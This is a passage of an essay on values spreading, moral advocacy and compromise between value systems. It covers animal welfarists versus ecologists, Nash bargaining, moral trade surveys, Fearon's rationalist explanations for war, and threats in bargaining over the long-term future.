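The formula also leaves out what Bob's converts would otherwise have supported. N is fixed, so each convert leaves another camp, whose members can make the same calculation. Tomasik's list of people who could use his argument includes lovers of complexity, people who want as many proofs in number theory as possible, and Christians who might simulate vast numbers of tiny minds that accept Jesus as their saviour. If all these groups recruited at the same rate, their shares would stay the same and none of them would be working on survival.

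His answer was that governments and ordinary people would still try to prevent extinction because they don't want their children to die, so a few altruists who switched to recruiting would hardly change the risk. That may be true, but it shows only that their defection does little damage. Each group's gain would still come at the others' expense. Tomasik later added a note to the essay disowning it to the extent that it encourages people to defect in such dilemmas, and said he had come to find Christiano's case for compromise more persuasive than he did at first.

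### How sure should an advocate be?

Dickens (2015) had recently changed his mind about spreading values when he wrote *On values spreading*. He gave his entire donations budget to animal charities in 2014 and 2015, when he generally accepted that spreading values was the most important thing to do. He finds no obvious flaw in Tomasik's mathematics, but the inputs come from the reader's intuition and not from evidence about what people value or how easily they change. It is tricky for an animal charity to measure whether its leaflets lead people to eat less meat, and much harder to find out whether those people now think differently about animals or will pass the new attitude on to others.

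Dickens also worries about overconfidence. He believes he has reflected on his values more carefully than perhaps 99.9 percent of the population. That leaves about 7 million people who have reflected as carefully as he has, and many of them disagree with him. If they all campaigned for their values, most would be promoting something Dickens considers a mistake. He concludes that people should spread values only when they are highly confident of them, particularly when others are spreading rival values and the contest is zero-sum. He is confident enough to promote the view that many animals matter, but not the view that the universe should be filled with tiny happy beings.

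Dickens's last reason for preferring to work on extinction was urgency. Human values seemed to him to be improving anyway, while civilisation had perhaps a 20 percent chance of collapsing within a century. He thought extinction considerably more likely than a permanent commitment to bad values that left people alive. A commenter replied that if humans kept control of advanced AI, they would probably use it to favour particular values or give most of the power to particular groups. Dickens answered that he hadn't thought this especially likely, and that it made him less sure that he could reason about the far future at all. If lock-in is as likely as MacAskill and Assadi think, there may not be time to wait for values to improve on their own, though the doubts about evidence and overconfidence remain.

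Dickens makes an exception for good arguments. Even if his conclusions are wrong, he expects people who can judge an argument well to benefit from hearing it.

### Persuasion that people want

Tomasik builds on a similar thought in his essay on compromise. An activist who persuades people that the death penalty is wrong shifts support from one faction to another. If she does so with facts, logic and clear thought experiments, she also improves what society knows, which most people should welcome. Students in a seminar likewise gain from each other's comments even when they came in disagreeing. But few people want others to be persuaded by deceptive pictures, ominous music or smears.

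Tomasik borrows an example in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he knows he would then kill, and he doesn't want to do that now. Judged by his present values, someone who slipped the pill into his tea would harm him, even if the changed Gandhi were pleased. Tomasik treats underhanded persuasion the same way, as a transfer in which one side loses as much as the other gains.

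Persuasion can harm a third party even when the person persuaded welcomes it. Suppose a welfarist gives a talk about how fawns die, and a listener who used to support the preservationist is glad to have heard it and changes sides. The preservationist has lost an ally. With the values from the three-outcome example, B would lose 0.8 points if a campaign moved 0.01 of probability from B's best future to A's. An honest campaign would leave B better off only if living in a society that responds to good arguments is worth more than 0.8 points to B. It might be, if B believes B's own arguments are good and could persuade people later.

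It isn't always obvious which methods of spreading values are honest. Dickens suspects that people would agree with him more often if technology let them feel what it is like to be a chicken. A commenter objected that one could just as well modify people to recognise how amazing paperclips are. Dickens replied that giving someone an experience and letting her preferences follow is different from altering her preferences directly. That seems right, but whoever chooses the experience still has a lot of power. A film of deer starving in February and a film of a wolf teaching her cubs to hunt can both be accurate, but someone who sees only the first may end up with a very different opinion of nature from someone who sees only the second.

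Tomasik tests his distinction with the example of Farmer Joe, who believes that African Americans deserve to be slaves and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. Tomasik accepts that persuading Joe, even with purely intellectual arguments, would technically harm him, because the hearer decides which methods of persuasion are legitimate and Joe considers them all underhanded. But Joe's side has almost no power over the future, so any compromise would be more than 99 percent against slavery. Alternatively, opponents of slavery could offer Joe something he wants, such as a couple of extra shirts, in return for listening to their arguments.

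An honest method and a willing hearer usually go together, but in Joe's case the method is honest and the hearer is unwilling. If his unwillingness is enough to make an argument underhanded, anyone can protect any opinion by refusing to discuss it, and the most closed-minded people get the most protection. It makes more sense to judge the method by whether it gives the hearer true information and leaves him free to reject the conclusion. By that test, a sound argument against slavery isn't manipulation, even if Joe hates hearing it. He may still lose something as judged by his present values, so we can use the test to judge whether an advocate has treated her hearer fairly, but not whether everybody gains.

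### Who is missing from the bargain?

The shirts would go to Joe, but the people he wants to enslave have far more at stake, and they are not part of the deal. Tomasik's solution works because the opponents of slavery happen to be stronger. In a society where slaveholders had 99 percent of the power, the same method would produce a compromise 99 percent in favour of slavery. Tomasik acknowledges that compromises inevitably give more to those with more power, and says there seems to be no way around it.

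This is also a problem for Christiano's advice. Suppose planters and abolitionists are spending heavily on rival campaigns, and someone persuades both to stop and build a harbour together. The planters are delighted, and the abolitionists may be satisfied too if they care about trade and doubted they would win. If we count only these two groups, they have stopped fighting over shares of the total and increased it. But the enslaved people on the plantations are no better off, and nobody is campaigning for their release any more.

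In a bargain of this kind, people without power count only as much as someone with power cares about them. When an abolitionist wins a convert, she therefore strengthens her own side and also increases the weight the bargain gives to enslaved people, who had been left out. The planters still lose, so her success is not a Pareto improvement. But it is misleading to describe it as only a transfer of influence, because she sought that influence to free other people.

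Dickens likewise observes that chickens don't try to spread their values, so nobody can strike a deal with them, but they clearly have an interest in not suffering on a factory farm. He suggests that getting people to act on that interest is a kind of cooperation.

Baumann replied to Christiano in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on reducing future suffering. He argued that wider concern for animals or more altruism does no expected harm to anyone, especially if people would otherwise act selfishly. A reader objected that people who care about animals will spend less on helping humans, which seems a fair point when budgets are fixed.

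Baumann also claims that even pure promotion of one's values is positive-sum unless the two sides' values are completely opposed. But the parties in the three-outcome example are not completely opposed, and a campaign that only moves probability between their best futures is still zero-sum. His better argument is that a little concern for suffering may prevent a lot of it, because people adopt the least demanding measures first. Societies that care only slightly about farm animals already require slaughterhouses to stun them. An advocate content with such measures can achieve a lot without taking much from anybody.

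By Anthis and Paez's (2021) definition in *Moral circle expansion*, a community's moral circle has expanded since some earlier time if the community now gives more moral consideration to beings that used to receive less than full consideration. An expansion in this sense can be good or bad. Anthis and Paez think the circle should ideally include every sentient being, meaning every being that can have good or bad experiences. They argue that people should consider every being their choices could benefit or harm, and that humans currently leave many of these beings out.

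They distinguish what people say about who matters from what their choices imply. In one survey they cite, about 87 percent of US adults agreed that farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do. Yet about 99 percent of farmed animals in the country live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5 or 6 percent since 1999. An advocate who points out this gap asks people to act on something they already believe. That is easier to defend than giving them a new belief they don't want, though some people may respond by concluding that they care less about pain than they thought.

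Speaking for the voiceless is not always an exception to Christiano's argument, because people disagree about who or what counts. Opponents of abortion also say they speak for someone who has no voice, and their critics deny that an early fetus has interests of the relevant kind. A preservationist may say that she speaks for a species or a forest. Anthis and Paez allow for views on which ecosystems matter in their own right, though they don't find those views persuasive. Whether a being can suffer is partly a question for science, but the advocates also disagree about whether only suffering and enjoyment matter, so "you forgot to count them" can itself be a value claim.

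The beings affected also differ in how well others can know what they want. Enslaved people could say they wanted to be free, but a deer can't say whether it would rather have a short wild life or none, and the welfarist and the preservationist may both be wrong about what it would prefer. A digital mind might say it was content because its maker had trained it to say so.

Anthis (2018), in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, is especially worried about such minds. He thinks that powerful future beings may well use large numbers of weaker ones as workers, as experimental subjects or in war games, and may not care about minds that have no faces to show pain. He also points out that changing values can make a larger difference than ensuring survival. If the best future is worth 100 and the worst −100, preventing extinction can at most turn 0 into 100, while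 a change in values might turn −100 into 100. These figures don't show how large a change an actual campaign would cause, and Anthis doesn't find comparisons of scale very useful. He thinks the best objection is that technical research on AI alignment may be easier than changing society, and he grants that most of the disagreement is a matter of intuition.

### Did advocacy end the slave trade?

Parliament outlawed the British slave trade in 1807. A social movement may have persuaded people that the trade was wrong, or economic change may have made it less useful, in which case the advocates may deserve little of the credit. Anthis and Paez, citing the historian Seymour Drescher, think the evidence overall favours the moral explanation, because the trade was still highly profitable in the years before the ban. If so, the campaign did come at others' expense, since merchants lost a profitable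 business. An advocate in the 1780s who avoided doing anything powerful groups would resent would not have challenged the trade.

Abolition is a weaker counterexample to Christiano's argument than it first appears. Christiano criticizes the hope that changing values today will eventually affect how a distant society uses its resources. The abolitionists wanted to stop a wrong that was happening to living people, and success would have been worth it even if British values had drifted back a century later. Abolition counts against his argument only if one expansion of moral concern leads to others.

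Anthis and Paez offer some evidence that success for one group leads to later success for another. William Wilberforce, who campaigned against slavery, also helped found what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, and the antislavery advocate George Thorndike Angell founded a similar society in Massachusetts. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill argued for the abolition of slavery, equality for women and consideration for animals. These examples show that certain people cared about several groups at once, but not that one group's success caused another's. Anthis and Paez acknowledge that growing wealth could have caused both successes.

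Technology and advocacy can also affect each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay gives the example of meat grown without animals. Concern for animals helps bring it about, and it may later make that concern easier to act on. Someone who thinks machines would have ended slavery without advocacy still has to estimate how much longer it would have lasted, because those years matter a great deal to the people enslaved during them.

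### Judging a campaign

Suppose a welfarist makes a film about deer that starve in winter, and wonders whether she is taking something from the preservationist. If she reports how many fawns die and cites her sources, viewers who change their minds have learned something, and the preservationist can answer with facts of her own. If she stages the footage, she has cheated both her viewers and the preservationist. To judge a technique, she might ask whether she would accept its use in a film that won her own supporters over to the other side.

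She should then consider whether the film helps anyone outside her movement. If it leads to a programme that reduces starvation, the deer benefit at the preservationist's expense. If it only makes people feel warmly towards her movement, nobody else benefits. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay mentions that many animal rights advocates support wilderness preservation, so even a film that converts thousands of people could increase the suffering she wants to prevent.

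The preservationist will probably respond. Suppose each side spends $1 million and public opinion ends up where it started. The $2 million was wasted if it went on slogans, but if it went on good arguments, the public is better informed though still evenly split, and Tomasik thinks that rivals of this kind may reasonably want to carry on. Even in a stalemate, each campaign offsets the other. If the welfarist stopped alone, opinion would move towards the preservationist and the deer would lose their advocate. She could save the money without that loss only if the preservationist stopped too.

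## Can different value systems do better by compromise than by contest?

If the welfarist and the preservationist agreed to stop campaigning at the same time, each would save $1 million and public opinion would stay where it was. They could also attempt a much larger agreement on how much of the future each side gets. Whether this is better than fighting for all of it depends on how much each side values a part compared with a gamble on the whole.

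### Half for certain, or an even chance of everything?

Suppose two equally strong sides compete for all the resources of the future. Each can fight for an even chance of getting everything, or agree to take half. If everything is worth 1 to a side and nothing is worth 0, fighting has an expected value of 0.5. The value of getting half depends on how value grows with resources.

| How value grows with the share of resources, s | Half for certain | Even chance of everything |
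|---|---|---|
| In proportion (s) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| As the square root (√s) | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| As the square (s²) | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A side whose value grows in proportion to its resources gains nothing from splitting the future's resources instead of fighting for them, except that it keeps what the fight would use up. If value grows with the square root of resources, four times the resources are only twice as good, so a guaranteed half is worth 41 percent more than an even chance of winning everything. For many personal wishes, value levels off even faster. Tomasik gives the example of an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself, with perhaps five or ten backups. She has almost no chance of winning the whole future in a fight, but a deal could give her nearly everything she wants and leave almost all the resources to everyone else.

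An agent whose value grows as the square of its resources would rather gamble than compromise. Tomasik imagines someone who believes that doubling the size of a happy brain makes it four times as valuable. This person wants all the matter in one brain, and half the matter would produce only a quarter of the value. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

A division can work even if only one side has diminishing returns. A side with square-root value would accept any share above a quarter, because √0.25 is 0.5, the expected value of an even fight. If the other side's value is proportional, it could keep 70 percent and hand over 30, and both would do better than by fighting. Tomasik compares this to insurance, where both sides gain because the customer minds the risk and the company doesn't. Even a side with squared value could accept 72 percent, worth 0.52 to it, and leave 28 percent, worth 0.53,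 to a side with square-root value. If both sides have squared value, no division is better for both than fighting, but they could toss a coin for everything and avoid the losses from a fight.

### Resources that the sides value differently

Sides with proportional value can still gain from a deal if they want different things. In another of Tomasik's examples, one group needs planets for the iron and carbon to make steel paperclips, and another needs stars for the energy to run simulations of flourishing minds. Suppose there are 100 stars and 100 planets. The simulators value a star at 3 and a planet at 1, and the paperclip makers do the reverse. Everything together is worth 400 to either group, so an even chance of winning it all is worth 200, the same as getting half the stars and half the planets. If the simulators take all the stars and the paperclip makers take all the planets, each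 group gets 300.

The Forethought essay on convergence lists other differences that could survive in a technologically mature civilisation. Some groups might care most about resources in our solar system, while others don't mind where theirs are. Some might want goods soon, to benefit people alive now, while others are happy to wait. Groups might also differ in their attitude to risks that nobody can remove, such as the chance that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

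Sometimes one use of a resource serves both sides. A group that cares only about bliss and a group that cares mainly about wisdom might build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Tomasik's example has a maker of paperclips and a maker of staples, with the first twice as powerful as the second. By default they would divide the steel two to one. Suppose someone then designs a staple with room for paperclips inside. The staple maker has no interest in paperclips, so it would add them only in return for more steel. If steel used in these staples also yields half as many paperclips as it would if used for paperclips alone, the staple maker can ask for half the steel instead of a third. The paperclip maker then gets the equivalent of ¾ of the steel, ½ from its own share and ¼ from inside the staples, which is more than the ⅔ it started with.

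Groups with different values can be better trading partners than groups with similar ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine Annie and Bob, who both think worship is the most important thing in life but worship different gods, and Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob want the same resources for rival purposes, and no ceremony can honour both gods in a way that satisfies them both. Either of them could probably strike a better deal with Claudia than with the other.

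### Ecologists and welfarists divide the wild

Tomasik's main example is a race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists. The welfarists would remove most wild habitats if reducing suffering required it. Whichever side controls the first AGI will impose its values on the future. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0 and has an even chance of winning, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

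But the ecologists may care more about the variety of species than the number of animals, and more about large, majestic animals than termites. The welfarists could offer to remove 60 percent of the wild animals that suffer, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. They could also add lifelike robot animals or simulated ecosystems without the suffering. If the ecologists consider this about 60 percent as good as a complete victory, each side gets about 60 percent of what it wants for certain, instead of an even chance of getting everything.

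The figure of 60 is a guess about what ecologists want, and some would put it much lower. Tomasik mentions that the philosopher Daniel Dennett was glad to have predators in his woods, even ones he never saw, and would have been less satisfied with robots. For someone who values nature because people leave it alone, a wilderness that welfarists have altered may be worth very little.

To find out how the sides might split the gains, Tomasik supposes that the best available deals lie on a curve,

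D = 100 − A²/100,

where A is the value of the deal to the animal welfarists and D is its value to the deep ecologists. Near the top of the ecologists' scale, concessions are cheap. Giving the welfarists their first 10 points costs the ecologists only 1.

Many points on this curve are better for both sides than fighting, and each side prefers a different one. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each can expect if they fail to agree. This rule works without an exchange rate between the two scales, because doubling one side's units doubles every product and the same deal still has the largest product.

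Suppose the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning. The disagreement point is then A = 20 and D = 80, and the product of the gains is

(A − 20) × (20 − A²/100).

At the maximum, a small change in A makes no difference to the product, so its derivative is zero:

20 + 0.4A − 0.03A² = 0.

The positive solution is A = 33.3, which gives D = 88.9. Tomasik gets 34 and 88 because he compares deals in steps of two points. Compared with fighting, the welfarists gain about 13 points and the ecologists about 9. The same method gives the results for other odds.

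| Welfarists' chance of winning | Fighting (welfarists, ecologists) | Nash bargain (welfarists, ecologists) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50, 50 | 61, 63 |
| 20% | 20, 80 | 33, 89 |
| 1% | 1, 99 | 6, 99.6 |
| 0% | 0, 100 | 0, 100 |

The welfarists' case for helping animals is equally good in every row, but the welfarists get less in the lower rows because they are weaker. The bargain therefore reflects power rather than fairness, and the animals have no say in it. Using a different bargaining rule changes little. For example, a rule that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain produces almost the same deal at odds of 80 to 20, about 34 and 89.

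A stronger side can get better terms, so the timing of the bargain also matters. Tomasik expects concern for wild animals to grow, so he would not want its supporters to settle early for too little. But waiting is also risky. For example, the internet company Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, and by 2012 the stock market valued it at less than that.

Changing what the sides want can also lead to a similar result. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* describes a hypothetical case in which the ecologists and the welfarists come to sympathise with each other until everyone gives the two goals equal weight. They would then choose roughly the policies that two equally strong factions would have agreed on. Nobody would have to enforce the deal, because everyone would want to keep it.

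### Trading on moral differences today

People can also make this kind of bargain on a much smaller scale. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In Ord's first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to help people in poor countries. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he wouldn't find it very hard to give up meat. Victoria cares about poverty, but not enough to give 1 percent of her income to fight it. She agrees to give the 1 percent if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they value much more.

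Trade is possible even between opponents. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a group that campaigns for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a group that campaigns for gun control. An onlooker suggests that they give the money to Oxfam instead, a charity they both like. This can work even if they disagree about which campaign is more effective. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then sees the two donations as worth a $500 advantage for their own side, and compares this with $2,000 for Oxfam. Each should accept if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

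Ord also considers cases where no single option suits both parties. For example, two people could achieve more on a Sunday afternoon if they worked on the same project, but each thinks the other's project is so much less important that joining it would be worse than working alone. They can take turns if the chance comes up every week. If it comes up only once, they can toss a coin, or the one whose project they choose can redirect some of her donations to the other's favourite charity.

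The main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating sausages, which Ord calls factual trust. People can support this with receipts, regular checks or a deposit that a cheat would lose. She also needs to trust that Paul wasn't about to become a vegetarian anyway, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. This is harder to establish, because no contract can settle what Paul would have done otherwise, and he may not know himself. It is easier among friends and for deals that last a year or so. A partner's moral views also matter, because someone who thinks breaking a promise is always wrong makes a reliable partner, but under most theories that judge acts only by their consequences, Paul should break the deal if nobody could find out and he could do more good that way.

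A deal can also harm people outside it. If the ecologists agree to give up the termites, anyone who loves termites is worse off. Ord accepts that such effects could outweigh the benefits, but thinks this is very unlikely if people of all views take part, because many trades will also please outsiders.

People have already made some moral trades. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites paired supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states with supporters of Al Gore in safe states. Each voted for the other's candidate, so Gore gained a vote where it could matter and Nader still got one towards the 5 percent he needed for federal funding. A federal appeals court later ruled such swaps legal. Governments have made larger trades. In 1987 Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. According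 to *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, an early draft by the political scientist Pelc, more than 140 such debt swaps have followed.

### Do people want to trade?

In two surveys in 2024, Pelc also tested Americans' willingness to trade. In the first, 2,244 people imagined that they had $100 for a political cause and had met someone with $100 for the opposite one. They then said whether they would agree that both of them give the money instead to a charity they liked, such as a children's hospital. When the causes were the Democratic and Republican parties, 86 percent agreed. When they were groups for and against abortion rights, 73 percent did.

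Pelc then tried to make the deal less attractive. For the second survey, Pelc questioned 2,139 Democrats and Republicans during the last days of the presidential campaign, and replaced the hospital with the conservation of public parks. About 83 percent still agreed to the deal, including 78 percent of strong partisans and 88 percent of moderates. People were about as willing to make the deal with a strong partisan on the other side as with a moderate, although they should gain more by keeping a strong partisan's money out of politics.

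About a quarter of people in the first survey said their main worry about the deal was that they didn't trust the other person to keep it. Only 4 percent of those with the party deal and 12 percent of those with the abortion deal said their main worry was betraying their beliefs. The first survey found no link between openness to moral trade and political ideology, and only a weak link with moral reasoning. The second found no link with moral reasoning. These results don't support the statement in Pelc's introduction that conservatives were less open to moral trade and people who judge acts by their consequences were more open.

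These high figures probably overstate how many real trades people would make. No money changed hands, and the survey gave everyone an imaginary $100 for politics whether or not they would have donated to a party. Someone who would rather give to a children's hospital anyway loses nothing by agreeing, so an opponent who makes a concession in exchange gains nothing. This is Ord's problem of counterfactual trust. Still, the surveys suggest that most people have no deep objection to such trades.

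In 2012 a website called Repledge tried to create a real market for deals like the one in the surveys, but it failed before it made a trade. It planned to match donations to the two parties and send both to charity. Ord supposes that legal doubts stopped it, since the Federal Election Commission had split three to three on some of the site's questions. Pelc reports that the commission eventually approved the site, but that Repledge lacked the roughly $2 million its founder thought it would cost to run.

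Pelc adds a reason why trade may be hardest where people need it most. A vegetarian and an advocate of open-source software can trade easily because each is nearly indifferent to the other's cause. If everyone had one cause that others were nearly indifferent to, and trading were frictionless, each could get as much of what they wanted as they would if everyone agreed. But in a polarised country, people's views on diet, religion and the environment line up with their party, and opponents run out of things that only one of them cares about.

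### Could trade produce a mostly great future?

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will converge on the right values, and think trade is the most likely route to a mostly great future. Trade requires only that some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, reach the right view, care about acting on it, and can bargain with everyone else. A rich collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can get most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money. Likewise, if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds and improving it is cheap, a minority who care a great deal could pay for it.

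Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's short summary of the argument, describes a compromise in which environmentalists get the Earth and utilitarians get distant galaxies. Advanced AI might also remove some present obstacles to trade by searching for deals nobody has thought of, making negotiation very easy, and enforcing contracts that no party could break.

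The argument for compromise is strongest when one side's wishes are easy to satisfy. If both sides want as many galaxies as possible, each for its own very specific use, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect trade to gain them little and each side's result to depend mostly on what it owned at the start. They guess that people with altruistic aims would be about ten times as common among those who want ever more resources as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand had such aims, altruists would make up about one in a hundred of the people competing for distant galaxies. If all the competitors started with equal claims, the altruists would end up with about 1 percent of what they wanted, even if they all agreed.

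The timing of the bargain also matters. People who still lack ordinary comforts might sell their claim to a galaxy for a good house and a long life, but they would ask a much higher price once they had both. People with cosmic ambitions therefore have a reason to make deals early, though the sellers might later feel cheated.

### Is there always a deal that beats fighting?

In *Prefer Peace*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson claims that every side can expect to get more of what it wants from compromise than from all-out conflict. His colleague Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2009), asks whether some people might be better at conflict than others, and adds that one willing combatant is enough to start a fight.

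Suppose two sides could fight over resources worth 100. The stronger side has an 80 percent chance of winning, and each side would lose 5 in the fight whoever wins. By fighting, the stronger side can expect 80 − 5 = 75 and the weaker one 20 − 5 = 15. These add up to 90, which is 10 less than they could divide by agreement, so both prefer any deal that gives the stronger side between 75 and 85 to a fight. A side that is better at conflict can demand a larger share, but both sides still gain from a deal. Caplan's first objection therefore fails as long as both sides lose something by fighting and neither enjoys it for its own sake.

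His second objection is harder to answer, because a deal both sides would prefer is useless if they can't reach it or keep it. A reader of Caplan's post asks what a compromise between European settlers and Native Americans would have looked like. Another replies that Native Americans would have been better off giving up most of their land if guaranteed the rest. But they had no such guarantee, and the United States broke many of the treaties it signed with them. Hanson added a note conceding that people can't always enforce deals, that showing interest in one may send the wrong signal, and that a side may need to threaten conflict to get the best terms.

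Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the central puzzle about war is why it happens when both sides would be better off agreeing on its eventual result in advance and avoiding the losses from fighting. An explanation of war between rational leaders therefore has to show what stops them from reaching such an agreement. Fearon thinks most of the usual explanations don't show this. For instance, the lack of a world government to prevent attacks doesn't explain why countries would choose a war that leaves both of them worse off than a settlement would. He finds two explanations convincing and a third logically possible.

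**Private information.** A side may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and may have a reason to lie about them. Suppose the welfarists don't know whether the ecologists are strong, with an 80 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 50 percent chance, and think both equally likely. The prize is again 100 and a fight costs each side 5. Strong ecologists will accept no less than 75, but weak ones will accept 45. If the welfarists offer 75, they avoid a fight and keep 25. If they offer 45, they keep 55 when the ecologists are weak, but when the ecologists are strong they have to fight and can expect only 15. The average of 55 and 15 is 35, so the welfarists do better with the lower offer, even though it brings a 50 percent chance of a fight.

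The ecologists could try to prevent this by announcing that they are strong. But weak ecologists would say the same thing to get 75, so the welfarists have no reason to believe them. Powell (2006) describes this as a trade-off between risk and return, since a larger offer makes peace more likely but leaves less for the side making it.

**Commitment.** Even if both sides know everything, one may later have a reason to break the agreement. Suppose the ecologists and the welfarists begin with equal strength and agree on the deal worth about 60 to each. The ecologists then grow faster, until they would have an 80 percent chance of winning a fight. They could now demand a new bargain, which by Nash's rule would leave the welfarists with 33. If the welfarists see this coming, they will prefer to fight at once, while fighting is still worth 50 to them. The ecologists would gladly promise not to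 reopen the deal, but nobody could enforce the promise. Fearon argues that preventive wars between rational states result from this inability to commit, not simply from one state growing stronger.

This matters for any contest in which the winner may become too strong to challenge. The post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states trying to build superintelligent AI, and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk that a state will attack before its rival succeeds. The race model makes a related point about safety, but its teams choose how many precautions to take, while a state that is falling behind may decide to stop the race by force.

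MacAskill and Moorhouse's unbreakable contracts would solve the problem if both sides could get them before the balance of power shifted. Tomasik is less confident that they would last. An agreement about the distant future has to bind minds that keep learning for billions of years, and he thinks it is very hard to make sure such minds keep their original goals. Distance also makes it difficult to check compliance. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, is 110 million light-years across, so if its galaxies sent delegates to a congress at the centre, the most distant galaxies would wait 110 million years for an answer. A galaxy that had broken the agreement could also destroy the inspectors.

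Tomasik therefore suggests that the sides divide the future before anyone leaves Earth. They could assign each faction its own region, or send out the same mixture of factions everywhere. A mixture would make cheating harder, since ecologists and welfarists would live in the same galaxy and could watch each other. It would also require them to go on living together.

**Stakes that nobody can divide.** Fearon's third explanation is that some things don't allow a compromise. His examples are abortion and the question of which prince should sit on the Spanish throne, though he finds neither fully convincing. Sides can usually get around this by linking one issue to another, paying compensation, taking turns or drawing lots. The welfarists and the ecologists can't compromise on whether a wolf kills a particular deer, but they can agree to let wolves hunt only in some valleys.

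Tomasik also cites a survey by Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli, who give five main reasons why negotiations fail. Three are Fearon's. The fourth is that leaders may profit from a war while others suffer the harm, which Fearon sets aside but considers very important in practice. The fifth is that bargains among three or more parties can be unstable. Suppose three groups divide 100 by majority vote and start with about 33 each. Two of them can take 50 each and leave the third with nothing. The third can then offer one of the two 60 and keep 40. Whatever the division, some pair can do better by agreeing on a different one, so no division is stable.

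### Things that people refuse to sell

Some people refuse a trade because of what it involves, not because the price is too low. Psychologists call the values they are protecting "sacred". Offering people money to give up a sacred value seems to make them less willing to compromise. Tomasik mentions disputes over abortion and holy land, and says that even Iran's nuclear programme has become a sacred value.

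Pelc found something similar by accident in the first survey. Before the question about the $100, some people read a short description of how members of Congress trade votes. Pelc expected this to make the deal seem normal, but it made people less willing to accept it. The effect was larger among people who judge acts by moral rules, and absent among those who judge them by their consequences. Pelc suggests that the comparison reminded people of what they dislike about moral compromise, though a dislike of Congress may also explain the result.

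The most generous offer is therefore not always the best one. An ecologist who believes that nobody has the right to end a species may be insulted if a welfarist offers her a thousand galaxies for the last wolves. Tomasik reports that people are more willing to give up one sacred value in return for another. The welfarist might instead promise never to interfere with the oldest forests if the ecologist promises never to take predators to other planets. Both promises would be painful to make, but each would be made in return for a similar sacrifice rather than a payment.

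### When one side has no need to bargain

A small group can do well in a bargain if it has some bargaining power. In the table of Nash bargains, welfarists with a 1 percent chance of winning get 6 points, because the ecologists lose so little by conceding the first few. With no chance of winning, the welfarists get nothing, even though the ecologists would lose just as little by conceding those points.

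MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore list concentrated power among the main things that could prevent trade from producing a good future. If a handful of people control everything, they have no reason to consider anyone else's values unless they already care about them. It is also less likely that any of them holds the right moral view. A ruler might still give the ecologists a planet, since that would mean giving up almost nothing, but the ecologists would have no power to demand it.

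Majority rule can also shut a minority out in a milder way. If most people care little about some good, or find it distasteful, they may ban it, and the few who value it most will be unable to buy it. MacAskill compares this to MDMA and psychedelics related to psilocybin. Most rich countries have made these drugs illegal, though from a hedonist's point of view they may be among the best things money can buy.

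### Threats

Moral trade can reward bad behaviour. Ord points out that someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat, hoping that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord doesn't expect this to make moral trade harmful overall, because people who believed it was making things worse would stop offering to pay. But someone can seek payment without waiting for an offer.

In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. This differs from driving a hard bargain because the threat leaves Bob worse off than if they had never met, whether or not he gives in. He would be no worse off if Alice merely refused to trade.

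The bargain between the ecologists and the welfarists shows how much one side can gain by making a threat. With even odds in a fight, they would agree on a deal worth 61 to the welfarists and 63 to the ecologists. Suppose some unscrupulous ecologists take charge and commit to breeding animals that suffer if the talks fail. Carrying out the threat would lower the welfarists' payoff by 50 points and the ecologists' by 5, so the disagreement point moves from 50 each to 0 for the welfarists and 45 for the ecologists. By Nash's rule, the new deal is worth 43 to the welfarists and 82 to the ecologists. Even though the threat is never carried out, the welfarists get less than the 50 they could have expected from an ordinary fight.

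If the welfarists respond with an equally damaging threat, one that would take 50 points from the ecologists and 5 from themselves, the disagreement point becomes −5 for both sides, and the deal gives the welfarists 58 and the ecologists 67. But if talks fail three times in ten, the welfarists can expect only about 39 (0.7 × 58 − 0.3 × 5) and the ecologists about 45. Both would then do better to fight without threats, but neither can safely give up its threat first.

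Carrying out threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future, especially on a downside-focused view. If 95 percent of resources go to happy lives and 5 percent to carrying out threats, someone who counts suffering 20 times as heavily as happiness scores the future at 95 − 20 × 5 = −5, which is worse than an empty future. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that preventing such threats is worth a serious effort even if it requires large sacrifices. They also note that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

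MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that all sides would agree to a law against threats or keep it in force, because those who expect to gain from threats have no reason to accept it. The parties would also need a definition that separates a threat from a refusal to trade, and they may disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

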